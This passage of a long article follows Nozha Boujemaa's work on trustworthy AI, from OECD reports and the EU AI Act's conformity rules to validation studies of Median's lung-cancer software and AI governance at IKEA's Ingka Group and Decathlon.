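Boujemaa later co-chaired an OECD working group on implementing trustworthy AI. Its report, *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021), gives organisations a way to compare technical, procedural and educational tools. By 2023 she was co-chair of the expert group on risk and accountability, according to the OECD. The group's work contributed to *Common Guideposts to Promote Interoperability in AI Risk Management* (2023), which compares risk-management frameworks by how they define, assess, treat and govern risks. Both reports are group documents, and a co-chair may have written little of the text.

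She also joined the World Economic Forum's steering committee on digital trust. The initiative's main report, *Earning Digital Trust* (2022), names auditability as one of eight dimensions that company leaders should consider. Her biography lists her committee membership but not what she contributed to the report. None of these documents requires companies to let anyone inspect their systems.

### What reached the AI Act

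The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Recital 27, part of the Act's introductory text, cites the 2019 guidelines and lists the group's seven requirements as non-binding principles. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties.

The binding rules for "high-risk" systems, in Articles 9 to 15, include many of the same requirements. They require risk management, good data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Societal and environmental well-being has no direct counterpart among them. Auditability is much better covered. Auditors need logs and documentation, and authorities can demand the documentation, the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code.

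Some of Metzinger's red lines also returned in the Act. Article 5 bans certain kinds of social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. Another article requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. But the Act exempts military uses, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a product meets the legal requirements. Who performs it depends on the kind of system:

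- For systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and most other listed areas, the maker does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management, documentation and design process, then signs a declaration.
- For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the maker can generally choose between self-assessment and an outside body if it has fully applied the EU's technical standards. Otherwise it must use the outside body.
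- For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the maker follows the procedure in those laws, which often involves an outside body.

The bank's credit-scoring model could therefore reach the market without any outsider examining it. This falls well short of the independent checks Boujemaa favoured, and of the yearly outside audits that the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms. The rules are still much stricter than ALTAI. The bank can't skip questions, must keep the evidence, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it breaks its obligations.

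The Act's recitals justify self-assessment as a sensible start because professional certifiers have little experience with these risks. This is reasonable, since an incompetent auditor may give customers false confidence. But certifiers will gain experience slowly if the law rarely requires their services. With self-assessment, much depends on whether authorities have enough skilled staff to inspect systems after they go on sale.

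They will have to wait to enforce these duties. The rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first set to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's article that month, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will escape the high-risk duties unless their makers later change the design significantly, which gives companies a reason to release systems before then.

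## Applying the requirements inside companies: Median Technologies, IKEA and Decathlon

Boujemaa became chief science and innovation officer at Median Technologies in January 2019. By November 2022 she was global vice-president for digital ethics and responsible AI at Ingka Group, the largest IKEA retailer. She still held that post at the time of an OECD event in 2023 and had moved to Decathlon by April 2024. Her biographies don't give exact dates for these later moves, and aivancity's career table still lists Median as her current employer.

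The biographies also give different titles for her role at Decathlon. The World Retail Congress listed her in April 2024 as Global VP, AI Innovation and Trust, and aivancity uses that title too. By 2026 the OECD called her Digital Trust Officer. Most likely her title changed and some pages are out of date.

### Looking for lung cancer at Median

Median's iBiopsy software, rebranded as Eyonis in 2023, checks CT scans for lung cancer. Screening scans often show nodules, small spots in the lung, most of which are harmless. Doctors judge them largely by size and growth, so a patient with a small nodule may have to wait months for another scan. The software uses a nodule's appearance to estimate how likely it is to be malignant, which could mean earlier treatment for some patients and fewer needless biopsies for others.

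Median Technologies put Boujemaa in charge of the scientific vision, innovation strategy and partnerships for iBiopsy. In the company's announcement she described its AI as "robust, trustworthy and at the service of human well-being", but she didn't explain how to test for these qualities. For lung software the main tests are fairly clear. The training scans should resemble those of future patients, the score shouldn't depend on the scanner, and the software should work at hospitals that supplied no training data. Doctors also need to know what to do with the score.

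In September 2021, Median released a validation study of the software whose development Boujemaa had overseen, though she may have left the company by then. According to AuntMinnie's *Median highlights AI lung cancer research*, Median trained the software on 1,224 patients with 11,392 nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study, and then tested it on 472 patients with 4,216 nodules. The software flagged 95.2% of the malignant nodules (its sensitivity) and cleared 95.7% of the benign ones (its specificity). Its AUC was 0.991, which means it would score a randomly chosen malignant nodule higher than a randomly chosen benign one about 99% of the time.

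Even with these excellent figures, the software would raise many false alarms, because most nodules are benign. *3D-Morphomics, Morphological Features on CT scans for lung nodule malignancy diagnosis* (Munoz, Baudot and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar Median test set with 151 malignant nodules among 4,573. At the error rates of the 2021 study, the software would catch about 144 of those cancers, miss seven, and flag about 190 harmless nodules, so fewer than half of its alarms would be right. A third of the patients in that test set had cancer. Far fewer do in ordinary screening, so an even larger share of alarms there would be false. A doctor should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to look again, not as a diagnosis.

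Munoz and colleagues, all at Median, counted a nodule as malignant only if a biopsy had confirmed it, and used up to seven years of follow-up to confirm that other patients were free of cancer. They also put all of a patient's scans into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, scans of the same nodule taken a year apart could have ended up in both sets, and the software could have scored well by recognising the nodule.

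But a random split of one trial's patients doesn't test the software on new hospitals, so Munoz and colleagues also used a second public dataset. The AUC of their best automated model fell from 0.978 to 0.958 on that dataset, and a simpler model that used only the nodule's shape fell further, from 0.964 to 0.906. These drops are hard to interpret because the second dataset relied on radiologists' opinions instead of biopsies, so some of the apparent errors may have been the radiologists'. The team also left out nodules that the radiologists rated as uncertain, which probably made the test easier.

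*Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, though it dates from well after Boujemaa's time at Median. The study tested a newer Median system that detects and classifies nodules. The system's AUC was 0.98 on patients from the American trial and 0.945 on a separate group of 273 people. Within that group, the AUC was 0.969 for the American patients but only 0.874 for the Europeans.

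All the Europeans had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which damages the lungs and can make scans harder to read. General Electric scanners were used for 72% of them, compared with 8% of the Americans. The sample therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from the disease, the scanner or something else about European screening. A European hospital would want to know this before buying the product, and Median deserves credit for publishing the weaker result.

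Bodard and colleagues also compared the system with 20 radiologists on 481 patients. The system's AUC was 0.975, against an average of 0.89 for the radiologists. The radiologists missed 8.2% of the malignant nodules, and the system detected all of the ones they missed. However, it scored four of the 19 malignant nodules smaller than 10 millimetres as probably benign. Three of these four were attached to the lining of the lung, where doctors also struggle.

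This test compared the software alone with doctors alone. In a hospital, a doctor would see the software's score and might trust it too much or ignore it when it was right, so the two also need to be tested together. It also matters that 13 of the 15 authors worked for Median.

### Outside approval of medical software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes by risk. Makers of software that informs a diagnosis generally cannot certify it themselves. They must hire a "notified body", a certification organisation that a national authority has approved and supervises. The notified body inspects the maker's quality system and its technical file, which includes the clinical evidence. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can apply the CE mark and put the software on sale. The notified body then audits the maker at least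 once a year and visits unannounced at least once every five years.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence itself. Makers of many imaging tools use a route called 510(k), in which they show that their product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance, which usually describes the tests. In both systems, approval covers a stated use, and a maker that changes its software significantly needs another review.

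This is close to what Boujemaa wants for AI in general, because the reviewers can see the company's evidence and can keep the product off the market. In the European version, the maker chooses and pays the notified body, a weakness it shares with the yearly platform audits under the Digital Services Act. The review still gives a scientist inside the company a strong argument for careful records, since the product cannot go on sale without them.

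Medical software is also easier to check than retail software, because a biopsy eventually shows whether the software was right about a nodule, while no comparable test can establish whether a shop's recommendation was fair.

### From policy to practice at IKEA

Ingka runs IKEA stores in 31 countries and has about 160,000 employees. Its digital ethics policy focuses on transparency, privacy and fairness, but sources differ on when it began. Ingka Group's *How IKEA is approaching AI for the benefit of all* (2023) gives 2020, while Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Ikea stores owner Ingka Group makes commitment to the ethical and responsible* (2023) gives 2022. Kelly (2024), in *IKEA's approach to delivering ethical AI for all*, gives 2019. The company's own date of 2020 seems the most likely, and the policy may therefore have existed before Boujemaa arrived, with her job being to put it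 into practice.

The company has described several review steps:

- Ingka keeps a repository of its AI systems with a clear owner for each, and suppliers need its approval to use AI, according to Francesco Marzoni, its data chief at the time, in Partnership on AI's *Three minutes with Ingka Group*.
- Every product that includes AI goes through a self-evaluation and an ethical risk assessment, according to Ingka Group's *How IKEA is navigating AI literacy in a world without instructions* (2025).
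- A task force set up in 2023, with members from the ethics, legal and digital teams among others, has to ensure that each AI project follows the company's guidelines.

These steps match several of the EU group's requirements, especially accountability. But the descriptions come from different years and leave out who makes the final decision when a product team and an ethics reviewer disagree.

In *Nozha Boujemaa shares her views on WEF Digital Trust Report* (2022), Boujemaa listed one retail project, a proof of concept for customer service support "with data observability and traceability". Observability means that engineers can monitor data as it moves through the company's systems. Traceability means that they can find where a piece of data came from. For example, if a customer complains about a late sofa and the support tool shows the wrong address, the team can find the database that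 supplied it and check whether other customers have the same problem.

She planned to build these capabilities into the foundations of Ingka's data platform. This is a good example of "responsible by design", because developers wouldn't have to rebuild them for each later tool that uses the platform. She also expected the project to make operations more efficient, which probably made it easier to fund. Under the review steps Ingka later described, the support tool would need an owner, a self-evaluation and a risk assessment. The public record ends with the proof of concept, so an outsider can't tell whether the tool reached customers or reduced errors.

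Other IKEA systems need different amounts of scrutiny. Barbara Martin Coppola, then IKEA Retail's chief digital officer, told MIT Sloan Management Review about a camera that scans a canteen tray and works out the bill. The customer can check the bill against the tray. Customers know much less about the model that Marzoni described, which picks the fastest and cheapest place to send each order from. A buyer sees a delivery date but not whether a faster option was rejected because it cost Ingka more.

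Ingka also says it won't use AI for human surveillance, "algorithmic hiring bias" or synthetic deception, such as fake voices. A company can choose not to use AI for surveillance or deception, but hiring bias can arise without anyone intending it, so a company has to test for it. Ingka has not published any such tests.

Training is the easiest part to check, but the published figures conflict. Ingka's 2023 announcement set a target of training more than 30,000 employees in 2024, while Retail Technology Innovation Hub and Kelly both gave 3,000. In November 2025, Ingka Group's *IKEA featured in European Commission's Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) reported that just over 4,000 people, about 2.5% of the workforce, had taken foundational courses. Either the 30,000 was a misprint or the company missed its target by a wide margin. The new target was to train about 70,000 people by the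 end of 2026.

One of the courses lasts 30 minutes and covers ethics, prohibited uses and how to judge AI output. Employees have to complete the training before they can use the more advanced AI tools, which gives them a reason to finish it. But the number of people who take the courses doesn't show whether anyone built a system differently afterward.

Ingka has published little about staffing. IKEA (2025) advertised a job on a team called "AI Adoption and Governance". Combining adoption and governance lets reviewers see projects early, but it also means that the people who promote AI have to say when the company shouldn't use it.

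In February 2023 Boujemaa gave a keynote titled "How to Build Proof of Trust in AI?" at the World AI Cannes Festival. For IKEA's customers, useful proof might be a completed risk assessment with trade secrets removed, or the number of projects that reviewers changed or stopped. Ingka does not appear to have published either. Its partnerships and its place in the Commission's repository show that it takes part in discussions about responsible AI, which is weaker evidence.

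### Decathlon

Much less information is available about Boujemaa's work at Decathlon. According to an undated speaker biography, she leads the company's research programme on generative AI for customer experience. She also sits on OECD expert groups on AI incidents and AI futures, and in April 2024 she was due to speak in a session on what retailers should fear and plan for. She does not seem to have published a view on generative AI or AI agents since 2023. This is a pity, because agents that act for a customer make her questions about traceability and accountability more pressing.

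At Artefact's *AI for Industry Summit* in September 2024, someone else from Decathlon said that staff often resist AI because they can't see how it reaches its decisions. Decathlon wanted to turn the black box into a "gray box" that shows some of the reasoning. This would help a stock manager decide whether to accept a forecast, but it wouldn't give customers any information.

Decathlon's data chief told datageneration, in *Decathlon*, that a company should estimate the cost and value of AI agents at the start, then measure cost, value and usage after deployment. These are reasonable business measures, but if an agent can issue refunds, a trust officer would also want a log of its actions, an error rate and a named person who can switch it off.

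### How much an ethics officer can change

One objection to these posts is that the company pays the ethics officer, decides which projects the officer sees and can ignore the advice. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found that product launches took priority, ethics fitted badly with companies' performance metrics and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these employees relied on. Employees who raised problems also took considerable personal risks.

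These workers were at technology companies, so the findings may not fully apply to a furniture or sports retailer. But the third problem may well exist at Decathlon. According to datageneration, the company's data and AI team reorganises continually and considers this healthy. Boujemaa's role there also combined innovation with trust, at least under her earlier title. If she ran the generative AI programme and judged whether it was trustworthy, she was partly checking her own work. Jerome Dubreuil, a Decathlon executive, said in Egon Zehnder's *Discussing AI* (2024) that a chief AI officer should focus on delivering business value in line with the company's ethics.

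EU law already offers a model for giving AI ethics officers more independence. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a data protection officer reports to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss the officer for doing the job or give instructions on how to do it. The officer can't veto a product, but can object to one without risking dismissal. The AI Act creates no equivalent post, so an AI ethics officer has only the protection the employer chooses to give.

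The best reply to the objection is that some choices can only be made inside a company. An outside auditor arrives too late to decide whether a company keeps a record of its training data, and Median's choice to rely on biopsies determined how far its later accuracy figures could be trusted. This is a good reason for companies to employ people like Boujemaa, but it doesn't show that companies follow their advice when others disagree. None of the three companies has published a case in which she delayed, changed or stopped a product, though firms rarely publicise such disputes.

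Her position was probably strongest at Median, where a regulator would eventually ask for the evidence. From December 2027, the AI Act will give her counterparts at retailers similar support for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Those rules will not cover most product recommendation and delivery systems, where ethics officers will still have to rely mainly on persuasion.
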